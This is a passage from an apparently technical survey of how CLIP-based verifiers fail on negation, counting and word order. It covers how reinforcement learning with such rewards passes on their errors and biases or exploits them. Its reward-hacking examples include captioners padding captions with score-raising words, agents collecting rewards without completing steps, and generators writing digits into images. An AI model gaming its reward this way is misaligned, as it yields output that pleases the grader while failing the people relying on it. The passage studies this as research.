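| Before and after | 0.9% | 0.2% |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions. The estimates are rough because the samples are small, but the figure for negation words is consistent with a separate count. According to *Know-Thy-Not* (2026), earlier researchers found negation words in only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M.

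Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million, so the training data includes many examples of negation. But training does little to make the encoder use the negation, because a caption such as "a kitchen with no people" is easy to match to its image from "kitchen" alone.

People usually leave counts and negation out of captions from habit, though they can include them. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption 100 COCO photographs. Under COCO's original instructions, 23 of the 100 captions included counting and 2 included negation. When the instructions asked for both, the numbers rose to 39 and 52.

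The team also tested whether scale would solve the problem, using 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, training data (80 million to 2 billion pairs) and length of training. Negation hardly improved with more computing power, and the error rate stayed at about 87%. Spatial relations didn't improve at all, and the models scored 26% to 31% on a four-way choice between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall, because it raised the negation score from 11.5% to 15.5% but cut the counting score from 43% to 23%.

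Counting did improve with scale, but so slowly that matching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. The paper's title is therefore better supported for negation than for counting. The team acknowledges that such extrapolations can fail at much larger scales. Still, developers can't expect the next larger version of CLIP to understand "no cars" because of its size alone.

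### Repairs for negation

If negated captions are scarce, the obvious remedy is to make more. Alhamoud and colleagues generated about 70 million captions for 10 million web images. They used a language model to write the captions and an object detector to check that the negated objects were absent. Fine-tuning on these raised CLIP's accuracy on NegBench's COCO questions from 39% to 54%. Fine-tuning on the same images with their original captions lowered it to 35%, so the gain came from the new captions. But 54% is poor for questions most people would find easy.

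Training on one kind of negation may not help with another. Xu distinguishes captions that are false because they deny something in the picture from captions that correctly say something is absent. CoN-CLIP, an earlier fix, was trained on the first kind. It scores 99.7% on CC-Neg, which tests whether an encoder matches an image to its original caption rather than to a copy with one object negated. The negated caption is always wrong, so an encoder can do well by giving a low score to any caption containing "no", "not" or "without".

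CoN-CLIP seems to have learned something like this. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gives all negated captions nearly the same vector, whatever they negate. On NegRefCOCOg, where the negated captions are true, it does slightly worse than the original CLIP. Xu trained Omni-NegCLIP on both kinds of caption:

| Encoder | CC-Neg (choose between two captions) | NegRefCOCOg (choose between two images) | NegBench, COCO (choose from four captions) |
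|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Original CLIP | 66% | 58% | 39% |
| CoN-CLIP | 99.7% | 55% | 26% |
| NegationCLIP | 66% | 64% | – |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.6% | 65% | – |
| CLIPGlasses | 97% | – | 35% |
| CLIP fine-tuned by Alhamoud and colleagues | – | – | 54% |

Even the best repair picks the wrong one of two images about a third of the time.

CLIPGlasses takes a different approach and leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, trained one small network to extract the negated concept from the caption and another to decide how heavily to penalize it. The new score is

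score = v · t − λ (v · n)

where v is the image vector, t the caption vector, n the vector for the negated concept and λ the size of the penalty. For "a street with no cars", n represents cars, so a picture with cars loses points. The penalty is larger for "no" than for "may not be".

When a negated concept is subtracted from a caption's vector, the subtraction has to be large enough that images without the concept score higher than images with it. *Know-Thy-Not* criticizes an older method that removes the concept from the vector, because this dilutes the concept without rejecting it. With "cars" removed, the prompt is effectively "a street", and streets with and without cars score about the same.

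In principle, a single text vector could do this. With a fixed λ, the CLIPGlasses formula can be rewritten as v · (t − λn), an ordinary comparison between an image vector and one adjusted text vector. Kang and colleagues argue that no space like CLIP's can properly represent both basic content and negation, but ranking pictures for one prompt is easier.

The results so far are modest. On NegBench's COCO questions, CLIPGlasses scores 35%, better than CoN-CLIP's 26% but below the 39% that Alhamoud and colleagues measured for the original CLIP. This comparison is uncertain because the two papers seem to have run the test differently, since NegCLIP scores 10% in one and 29% in the other.

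Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether CLIP already represents negation internally. They used a language model to write negated versions of 4,000 COCO captions, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish them from the originals using the text encoder's activations. The classifier was at least 99% accurate at the fourth layer. This shows that the activations indicate whether a caption contains a negation, but not that they represent which object is absent.

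The classifier's weights define a direction w that points from ordinary captions towards negated ones. At each layer of the text encoder, the team shifts the activation h a little way along it:

h → (1 − α) h + α ‖h‖ w

The factor ‖h‖, the length of h, keeps the shift in proportion to h. An α of 0.13 worked best, and larger values distorted the rest of the caption's meaning. The team tested this by searching 25,000 photographs with 900 short queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". The share of queries with a correct top result rose from 45% to 54% without fine-tuning CLIP. The model that Alhamoud and colleagues had fine-tuned on millions of captions did about as well, and which of the two scored higher depended on the model that judged the results.

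The same study warns that standard retrieval metrics overstate progress on negation. They count a search as successful only if it returns the image the caption was made from, so other images that fit the caption count as errors. An encoder can also raise its score by improving on other parts of the caption without handling negation any better. *HANCLIP*, for example, reports that its method raised the sum of six such scores on negated captions from 326 to 362, but we can't tell from that sum how much of the gain came from negation.

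Sammani and colleagues instead had a vision-language model judge whether each result contained the excluded object and whether it matched the rest of the query. For the original CLIP, 47.2% of top results matched the rest of the query, and 40.3% did so and left out the excluded object. For NegCLIP, the figures were 62.0% and 53.1%. Almost all of NegCLIP's advantage came from finding better matches for the rest of the query. Among the results that did match it, the excluded object was absent about 85% of the time for CLIP and 86% for NegCLIP.

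The team also tried ten unusual queries, such as "a book not made of paper", each with ten generated images that fit and ten that didn't. The top result was correct for six queries with the original CLIP, eight with the steered version, and five each with NegCLIP and the model fine-tuned on NegBench's synthetic captions. CoN-CLIP got none right, despite scoring 99.7% on CC-Neg. With only ten queries, a gap of one or two means little, but there is no sign that fine-tuning helped.

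## The view that the trained model inherits the errors

If CLIP gives a red cube on a blue ball the same score as a blue cube on a red ball, training on that score can't teach a generator which of the two to draw. Training may improve the features of the pictures that CLIP does detect, but the generator will probably keep swapping the colours as often as before. This is the main reason to expect a trained model to share its verifier's errors, and it follows from how the training update works.

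### Why the pushes cancel

Split each picture into its content z (the objects, colours, lighting and style) and its arrangement a (which colour is on which object). The generator's probability of drawing the picture is then π(z) · π(a | z), where the second factor is the probability of the arrangement given the content. With a plain reward r, reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights, on average, in the direction

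E[ r · ∇ log π(z) ] + E[ r · ∇ log π(a | z) ]

Here E is the average over the generator's own pictures, and each ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes that content or arrangement more likely. If the reward depends only on the content, the second term is zero, because for any given content

r(z) · Σ π(a | z) ∇ log π(a | z) = r(z) · ∇ Σ π(a | z) = r(z) · ∇ 1 = 0

The sums run over the possible arrangements, whose probabilities always add up to 1.

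Suppose a single weight controls the arrangement through a logistic curve, and the generator gets the colours right 70% of the time. If every picture earns a reward of 1, each correct picture raises the weight by 0.3 and each swapped one lowers it by 0.7. The average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

The number of swapped pictures can still rise. Suppose that 60 of every 100 pictures contain both objects before training and 90 do afterwards, and that 30% of these have the colours swapped in both cases. The swapped pictures then increase from 18 to 27, and the correct ones from 42 to 63. A benchmark that counts correct pictures would show a large improvement, although the generator is no better at binding colours to objects.

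The derivation covers only the direct effect of training on the arrangement. The same weights also produce the content, so learning to draw sharper cubes could make the colours more or less accurate as a side effect.

### What GRPO does with a trivial difference

Real scores almost never tie exactly. With a plain reward, a tiny difference between two pictures produces a tiny update, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes it full-sized. Suppose the generator draws four pictures for the cube prompt, all containing both objects:

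| Picture | Colours | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.302 | +0.0015 | +1.34 |
| 2 | swapped | 0.300 | −0.0005 | −0.45 |
| 3 | swapped | 0.301 | +0.0005 | +0.45 |
| 4 | right | 0.299 | −0.0015 | −1.34 |

The two correct pictures have an average advantage of zero, and so do the two swapped ones, so training does not favor correct binding. But the squared advantages still average 1, as they do in any group whose scores differ at all. The earlier group of cube pictures, two of which lacked an object, had a spread about eleven times as large and would have about eleven times as much influence on the generator as this group, but dividing by the spread makes the two groups count equally. From this group, the generator learns whatever sets pictures 1 and 3 apart from the others, which might be brighter light.

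Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* that differences between CLIPScores this close together may be only noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the result an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They found that HPSv2 often gives very similar scores to similar pictures drawn for the same prompt.

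*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a reward as r = f + ε, where f is the output's true value and ε is noise. GRPO divides by roughly the square root of Var(f) + Var(ε). When the outputs in a group have nearly the same true value, almost all of the spread is noise, and the division scales it up to the size a real difference would have. The same happens when a verifier is blind to binding, even if the pictures differ in value, because the score reflects none of that difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so a spread eleven times smaller raises it about 120-fold, other things being equal.

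Developers can leave the division out. This is what distinguishes Dr. GRPO from GRPO, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), since both subtract the group mean. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* reports that dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of a language model's answers when the reward was noisy. Sun and colleagues raise each score difference to a power greater than 1, so that a difference one-tenth as large has less than one-tenth the effect on training, and then divide by the spread of the whole batch instead of the group's. They tested this on FLUX.1 Dev, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, using GenEval, a benchmark that checks properties such as the number, colour and position of objects. The generator scored 0.67 with their method and 0.54 with ordinary GRPO on the same rewards.

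That large gap suggests that inflating trivial differences can damage skills the generator already has. But shrinking a training update that contains no information about binding doesn't add that information, so at best these methods leave the generator's binding as it was.

### When the model contains the encoder

An encoder can also pass on errors as a component of the model, without grading anything. Many image generators use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, and many language models that accept pictures use CLIP's image encoder.

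Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, studied language models of this kind. They looked for pairs of pictures whose vectors are nearly the same in CLIP (cosine above 0.95) but clearly different in DINOv2, an image network trained without any text (cosine below 0.6). They wrote 300 easy questions about the differences in 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4V and Gemini were the only models to beat guessing.

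The team then sorted the questions into nine types, including orientation, counting and colour. Two open models built on CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to do badly on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This is weak evidence of inheritance, because there are only nine types and some may be hard for any model. A better test is to change the encoder. When the team fed DINOv2's features into LLaVA alongside CLIP's, LLaVA's score on the pairs rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, and it followed instructions as well as before. The test favours DINOv2, because the team had chosen pairs that DINOv2 could tell apart, but two other image-only encoders gave similar gains. All of these language models date from 2023, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

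A model that contains CLIP need not share all of its errors. Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's image vectors usually do record which colour belongs to which object, but that CLIP loses this information when it compares the image with a text. A language model that works directly from the image features skips that comparison, so it could learn to match colours to objects correctly. But if CLIP gives two pictures almost the same features, the language model has much less information for telling them apart.

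*Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner experiment on the text side. It uses NegationCLIP, one of the repaired encoders in the earlier comparison of negation methods, which was made by fine-tuning only CLIP's text encoder on 229,000 image-text pairs with negated captions. The new text vectors stay close enough to the old ones that the encoder can replace the original in Stable Diffusion without further training of the generator.

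They tried this with 107 prompts such as "a street with no lights", drawing five pictures for each. A separate vision-language model checked that the subject was present and the excluded thing absent, and a picture passed only if both were true:

| Generator | Original CLIP text encoder | CoN-CLIP | NegationCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 29.5% | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| SDXL | 30.8% | – | 42.1% |

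The team changed only the text encoder, so the difference must come from it. CoN-CLIP's result supports the same conclusion, because this encoder gives all negated captions nearly the same vector, and putting it into the generator made the pictures worse. But even with NegationCLIP, more than half of the pictures failed, so either the repair is incomplete or other parts of the generator also cause failures. On a test of general faithfulness to the prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored about the same as before, while SDXL's score fell from 0.849 to 0.802.

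If a developer trains such a generator with CLIP as the verifier, the generator and the verifier use the same text encoder. If that encoder represents "a street with no cars" almost as it would "a street with cars", the generator gets poor instructions and the verifier can't correct it.

### When the encoder only grades

More often the policy and the verifier are separate models, and the score is the only link between them. In that case, the inheritance view predicts that the policy will improve at whatever the verifier can judge and stay the same at everything else.

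Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, ran a comparison that comes close to testing this. They used GRPO to train Janus-Pro-7B, an image generator that can also write text, to plan each picture in words before drawing it, and they repeated the training with different rewards. One was the CLIP-based HPSv2. Another was an object detector, which checks whether the requested objects are present, and in the right number and position where the prompt specifies them. A question-answering model checked each object together with its attribute, as in "a red dog?". The last was a larger vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the picture fits the whole prompt. These are the scores on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts with several objects:

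| Reward | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial relations | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.636 | 0.353 | 0.494 | 0.206 | 0.309 |
| HPSv2 | 0.813 | 0.605 | 0.731 | 0.238 | 0.301 |
| Object detector | 0.742 | 0.514 | 0.649 | 0.304 | 0.310 |
| Question-answering model | 0.817 | 0.602 | 0.731 | 0.297 | 0.309 |
| Whole-prompt judge | 0.782 | 0.564 | 0.701 | 0.330 | 0.310 |

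The result for spatial relations fits the prediction. HPSv2 raised the score by 0.03, while the other rewards raised it by 0.09 to 0.12. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to HPSv2's "weak relation comprehension". Using HPSv2 and the detector together brought the score to 0.319 without lowering the scores for colour, shape and texture, which shows that Janus-Pro was able to learn more. The last column is much less informative because T2I-CompBench grades the relations in it with CLIP's own similarity score, and all the generators that Jiang and colleagues list, old and new, score between 0.29 and 0.32.

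The prediction seems to fail on the benchmark's tests of attribute binding, which are the colour, shape and texture columns. HPSv2 did about as well on these as the question-answering model, which checks attributes explicitly, and better than the other two.

The improvement probably came partly from the generator leaving out fewer objects. Training on the detector, which never checks attributes, still raised the colour score by 0.106, or 60% of the gain from training on HPSv2. For shape and texture the proportion is about two-thirds. Jiang and colleagues attribute the detector's gains entirely to more of the requested objects appearing. The same effect raised the number of correct pictures from 42 to 63 in the invented example above, with no improvement in binding.

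At least a third of HPSv2's gain is still unexplained. Training on human choices may have made HPSv2 more sensitive to binding than plain CLIP. Or HPSv2 may favour vivid, clearly separated objects, whose attributes are easier for the benchmark to recognize. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, so it supports the inheritance view for spatial relations and counts somewhat against it for attributes.

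### Preferences that the verifier teaches

Besides failing to correct errors, a verifier with a consistent bias can pass that bias on to the generator. The clearest evidence concerns gender and race. When a prompt mentions only "a person", a picture of either a man or a woman is correct, but a verifier that regularly scores men higher will push the generator towards drawing men.

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, followed such preferences from human choices to reward models and on to a trained video generator. They first measured how each reward model scored pictures of men and women doing the same thing, for prompts that left the gender open. Then they trained the generator on that reward model and had it make videos of people doing 42 everyday activities. Three vision-language models classified the people in the videos, and their verdicts on gender agreed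 closely with those of human annotators. The team reports the difference between the numbers of men and women as a fraction of the total, which converts into these percentages:

| Reward model | Its preference for men, in standard deviations | Men in the videos after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
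| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

In all five cases the generator moved toward the reward model's preference. Cai and colleagues built the last two reward models themselves, from pictures they labelled according to gender, so the shift in those two cases is hard to attribute to anything else. The published models' preferences also roughly match their training data. People preferred pictures of men for 18 of the 26 activities with enough comparisons in HPSv2.0's data, and pictures of women for 11 of 18 in PickScore's.

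The size of a verifier's preference poorly predicted its effect on the generator. HPSv2.1 preferred women by only 0.10 standard deviations, but it moved the generator slightly further than the model built to prefer women, which did so by 0.74. Small preferences may add up over a long training run. HPSv2.1 may also favour some style that the generator associates with women. A developer can't assume that a verifier's bias is harmless just because it looks small when the verifier is tested alone.

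Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model because they thought it would only reinforce the generator's existing bias towards men. The derivation above supports a weaker claim, that a reward that ignores gender should leave the share of men near 90%, apart from side effects. The team ran no experiment to show that the share would rise.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited reward models for image generators. They kept the generators' weights fixed and used the reward's gradients to adjust the random noise from which a generator starts a picture. They began with noise that produced, for example, an Asian doctor for the prompt "a photo of a doctor", and checked whether the person's apparent race changed as the score rose.

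With HPS as the reward, 89% of the pictures of non-White people turned into pictures of White people. The figure was 76% for ImageReward, another preference model, and 36% for plain CLIP. Some change happens under any optimization. The figure was about 20% for a control reward that only encouraged fine detail, and PickScore was hardly different at 21%. Minimizing the HPS score instead lowered the figure to about 25%, so most of the effect depends on whether the score is raised or lowered.

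PickScore had a different bias. It increased the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

CLIP's own figure is less certain because the team also used a CLIP image encoder to classify race. The two audits partly disagree, since Cai and colleagues found only slight ethnic preferences in the scores of HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1. Abdel Magid and colleagues never updated a generator's weights, so their results show which way the score shifts a picture, but not what a generator would learn from it. The gender results of Cai and colleagues are better evidence of inheritance because they come from training.

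### What the model already knew

The strongest objection to the inheritance view is that policies are rarely trained from scratch with a verifier. An image generator has usually learned from a huge number of captioned pictures before any verifier scores its work. If it swaps the colours in 30 of 100 pictures both before and after training on CLIP's score, the training has failed to correct the error but hasn't caused it. If it swapped them in only 5 of 100 before training, a verifier that can't detect the swaps may do no noticeable harm.

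Jiang and colleagues take a similar view of their own method. They chose reinforcement learning partly because Janus-Pro already had the basic abilities to plan and draw a picture, and training only had to combine them. A reward might bring out a skill this way without being able to measure it. This could explain some of the gain in attribute binding from training with HPSv2.

The objection also affects how to interpret shared errors. Generators and encoders both learn from captioned pictures, and captions seldom include what is absent or exactly where things are. The two can share weaknesses without either influencing the other. Janus-Pro scored only 0.206 on spatial relations before HPSv2 had graded any of its pictures. Anyone who compared HPSv2 only with the trained generator would find both weak on relations and might wrongly conclude that the generator had learned this weakness from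 the verifier.

The objection is weaker when the encoder is part of the generator, because everything the generator learned about prompts came through the faulty component. It also doesn't explain the gender results, because the share of men rose from 90% to 96% under one reward model and fell to 61% under another.

The objection is mostly right when a separate verifier can't detect an error. HPSv2 didn't cause Janus-Pro's weakness on spatial relations, but a developer who relied on HPSv2 alone would have missed most of the available improvement. Janus-Pro reached 0.330 on spatial relations with a verifier that could assess them and 0.238 with HPSv2.

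## The view that training exploits the errors

If the verifier gives a right picture and a wrong one the same score, training doesn't favour either. But if it regularly scores some kind of wrong picture higher than the right one, training makes that kind more common. People who hold the exploitation view expect this to happen often, because an encoder that reduces a whole picture or sentence to one vector is bound to overrate some outputs, and reinforcement learning searches for outputs with high scores.

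### How a small lead takes over

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the generator's cube pictures is streaked with both colours, and that CLIP scores the streaky ones 0.02 higher than the rest. With a plain reward and a KL penalty, the policy that best balances the score against distance from the starting model is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model, r(x) the score of picture x and β the coefficient of the penalty. Training to this optimum multiplies the odds of a streaky picture by exp(0.02 / β). If β is 0.004, the factor is about 148, and the share of streaky pictures rises from 1% to 60%. If β is 0.002, it rises to more than 99%. With no lead at all, the factor is 1 and the share stays at 1%, which is the inheritance case.

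Real runs usually stop well short of this optimum, and GRPO rescales the scores, so the numbers are only illustrative. But the formula shows why a rare fault can become the normal output, provided the generator sometimes draws a streaky picture for training to reinforce.

### Captioners that stop writing sentences

The clearest early case involves word order. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained a captioner to predict human captions of COCO photographs, then trained it further with a reward. For each photograph, the captioner wrote one caption by always taking the most likely next word and another by a wider search. The update made the second caption more likely if it received a higher reward than the first, and less likely if it received a lower one.

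They tried several rewards. CIDEr, the traditional one, measures how much a caption overlaps with captions people wrote for the same image.

| Reward in the second phase | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Relation words matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human captions only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 19.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 22.4% |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 24.9% |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 0.772 | 124.6 | 21.7% |
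| CLIPScore and a grammar score | 0.793 | 71.0 | 27.5% |

With CLIPScore as the only reward, the captions scored much higher with CLIP but lost nearly all their overlap with human captions. Some of that loss is harmless, because the new captions mention details that people had left out, such as a blue sign on a restaurant, but most of it isn't. A caption for a photograph of parked planes ends with "motion position area motionn". The captions for two very different photographs, one of an elephant and one of a man cycling past a train, both end with "motion stance ear stance". The captioner seems to have learned words that raise the score for almost any picture.

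Two weaknesses probably combined here. CLIP penalizes jumbled words only slightly, so the captioner's score fell little when it stopped writing grammatical sentences. That alone wouldn't explain why it added "stance". The extra words must also have raised its score, and without a strong penalty for bad syntax, it could keep adding them.

The last column of the table shows how a careless measurement can miss the damage. It gives the average share of words from human phrases about relations, such as "parked in front of", that appear anywhere in the caption. This share rose while the sentences were falling apart, because the measure ignores word order too. (The captions also did better on an image-search test, but that test used a CLIP encoder.)

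To repair the reward, the team made bad copies of human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, replacing or shuffling words. They fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder together with a small network that estimates the probability g that a caption is grammatical. The new reward was

reward = 2 × CLIPScore + g

This brought CIDEr back to 71.0, and the example captions read like normal English again. Adding CIDEr to the reward also prevented the collapse, but then CLIPScore hardly improved.

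The team then asked people to compare captions from the repaired model with captions from the model trained only on human captions, using 50 photographs and ten judges for each question. The judges preferred the repaired model's description of attributes 57.2% of the time and the other model's 36.8% of the time. On relations between objects the result was 44.6% to 44.2%, with the rest ties, so reward training produced no visible gain over the captioner's starting objective. The repaired model did better on relations against the model trained on CIDEr, by 49.2% to 39.6%, so it wasn't weak by the standards of the time. The grammar score depends only on the text, so it can penalize a jumbled sentence but not a grammatical one that gets the relations in the photograph wrong.

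Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, found an even worse collapse in three captioners with different image encoders. Training them with CLIPScore as the reward cut CIDEr from 110–127 to 1–3 and raised the average number of repeated words per caption from about 1.5 to 9–12. The team writes that the model appeared "to hack the metric" within a few steps, and connects this to CLIP's bag-of-words matching.

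To repair CLIP, they fine-tuned it to reject bad captions, and they compared two sources of bad captions. One was human captions corrupted by hand-written rules, such as swapping two words. The other was the degenerate output of captioners already trained on CLIP-type rewards. A captioner trained with the encoder fine-tuned on corrupted human captions reached a CIDEr of 41.2, while one trained with the encoder fine-tuned on degenerate output reached 81.4. Adding the corrupted human captions to the degenerate output lowered the score to 60.4.

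This weakens the case for repairs that fine-tune CLIP on swapped captions, such as NegCLIP. The fine-tuned encoder may reject the mistakes its designers thought of and still overrate the ones a captioner finds during training. Hand-made examples can still help. With the same type of image encoder, the grammar score that Cho and colleagues built from them reached a CIDEr of 71.0, close to the 72.0 that Moratelli and colleagues reached with self-generated examples. Hand-made examples may be more useful for training a separate score than for correcting the cosine itself.

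### Agents that skip the steps

Word order matters more in instructions than in captions. Reversing the steps in "Turn off the machine, then repair it", for example, makes the instruction dangerous. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that follow written instructions in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, an old platform game; Minigrid, where the agent must touch objects in a given order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. They fine-tuned CLIP on recordings of expert play and used its cosine similarity to reward behaviour that matched the current instruction.

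Before training any agents, the researchers altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions, and the similarity scores stayed high. They played recordings backwards and put "do not" in front of instructions. They also joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order on one side only or cut one side short.

They then trained agents with this reward and compared them with agents that got only an exploration bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it hasn't seen before. All the agents also received the game's own reward, which was very rare. The scores below combine the success rates on each game's subtasks, and higher is better:

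| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| CLIP, latest frame only | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, several recent frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| CLIP, latest frame, plus exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| CLIP, several frames, plus exploration bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The agents trained on CLIP's score did worse than agents with no extra reward, though only slightly worse in Montezuma. In that game, agents earned reward even for falling off cliffs.

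The agent can easily exploit this because the system shows the encoder one instruction at a time and moves on once the agent has earned a total reward of 2.0 for that instruction. Suppose that standing beside a ladder earns 0.25 per step because it looks much like climbing the ladder. After eight steps, the system moves on even though the agent hasn't climbed it.

The table shows that these rewards were bad, but not how much of the harm came from blindness to order. In Crafter, the instructions were also a problem, because a fixed list couldn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. In Minigrid, the encoder also often failed to reward correct behaviour, and the abstract shapes look nothing like the photographs CLIP learned from.

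A second experiment separates the two. In Montezuma, the team replaced CLIP with a simulated reward calculated from the game's internal state, so that they could choose its errors. The agents also had an exploration bonus, and their goal was to leave through a particular door:

| Simulated reward | Runs that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None (exploration bonus only) | 100% |
| Perfect | 100% |
| Also gives small rewards near each target | 73.3% |
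| Ignores the order of the instructions | 16.7% |

With the last reward, an agent could still earn the most by completing every instruction, but it could also collect the reward for the final one, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key. The agents kept returning to the locked door, and the exploration bonus didn't draw them away. This is the best evidence in these experiments that blindness to order can by itself ruin a policy. The test is extreme, though, because the simulated reward ignored order completely and the game offers almost no other guidance.

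Training the encoder on altered examples didn't solve the problem. The team had used manipulations like those in their tests as hard negatives, and in Crafter 98% of the fine-tuned encoder's positive verdicts on test recordings were correct, but the agents still did badly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the test recordings and the situations agents get into, though the unhelpful instructions in Crafter are also part of the explanation.

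Their own remedy, BiMI, replaces the continuous score with a single payment for each instruction:

reward = max(1[s ≥ q] − p, 0)

Here s is the similarity, and 1[s ≥ q] equals 1 if s reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise. The team sets q so that about 90% of correct examples pass. p is how often the instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" passed 30% of the time, the agent now earns 0.7 for it. An agent can no longer build up reward by hovering near the ladder, and instructions that nearly any behaviour seems to satisfy earn less.

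In Minigrid, this raised the score of the single-frame version from 12.4 to 37.5, still well below the 55.5 for exploration alone. In Montezuma, combining BiMI with the exploration bonus gave 0.267, against 0.174 for the bonus alone, so the encoder's score contained useful information once the rewards were limited. In Crafter, BiMI lowered the score from 9.4 to 7.95. Agents there have to drink repeatedly to survive, and BiMI gives less reward for anything that happens often. BiMI also doesn't check the order of steps, so a recording with the steps reversed still earns the reward if its similarity is above the threshold.

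### Writing the number instead of drawing it

In the best-known example with counting, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals (*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*). LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's image encoder, described each result, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. Stable Diffusion learned to write the number into the picture. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

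The judge was therefore not a bare contrastive encoder, which only compares two vectors and might have behaved differently. But the search for "nine hearts" returned a result containing the digit 9, which suggests that plain CLIP has a similar weakness, so a generator rewarded by CLIP could plausibly learn the same trick.

Black and colleagues show the trick as an example but give no rate, so it is hard to say how common it was. They also judged by eye when each model began to deteriorate, and took the pictures for their main results from the last checkpoint before that point. Readers who see only such pictures will underestimate how often training goes wrong.

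In the same paper, the team trained a model on four prompts with ImageReward, a preference model, and tracked a separate score for the pictures' beauty. This score began to fall within 25,000 calls to the reward for only one prompt, "four wolves in the park", which was also the only one that tested counting. That hints at a link with counting, but it may be a coincidence, because the score doesn't measure the number of wolves.

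### Recent image generators

The experiments described so far date from 2024 or earlier and used models that are small or weak by current standards. Newer experiments still show exploitation, though in a different form. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Dev on HPSv2, the score kept rising while picture quality collapsed at around step 160, with severely oversaturated colours. With UnifiedReward, a grader based on a vision-language model, the failure came later, as the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The team links HPSv2's earlier failure to its smaller score differences within each group, which GRPO inflates.

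Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two sizes of Janus-Pro on the prompts Jiang and colleagues used, with four of the same rewards: HPSv2, the object detector, the two together, and the whole-prompt judge. Throughout training they tracked eight scores, most of which were not used in the reward.

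The models mostly improved on scores similar to their own reward and got worse on others. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and a score for beauty but lowered the scores for having the right objects and matching the prompt. That run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200, while the other runs lasted about 3,000 steps. Training on the detector or the whole-prompt judge raised the scores for content and lowered those for appearance. PickScore and VQAScore did not rise consistently under any reward. The pictures fit this pattern, with glaring colours from the HPSv2 run and plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle from the other two.

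All four rewards also left pictures with structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, the team collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one clean and one with such a fault, and had different graders score them:

| Grader | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Faulty picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
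| Aesthetic score built on CLIP | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Whole-prompt judge | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPSv2 did about as well as chance. The aesthetic score was higher for the faulty picture in 58% of pairs, more than chance would easily explain, so training on it could plausibly increase the number of faults. The detector and the whole-prompt judge usually gave both pictures the same score, but when the scores differed, the clean picture scored higher about three times out of four.

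Hong and colleagues call the faults a universal form of reward hacking. However, three of the four rewards in their training runs were HPSv2, the detector or a mix of the two, and neither grader preferred faulty pictures in the test. They also report that none of the rewards made the pictures noticeably cleaner during training, which sounds more like inheritance. The oversaturation is better evidence of exploitation, because HPSv2's score rose as the pictures became less realistic.

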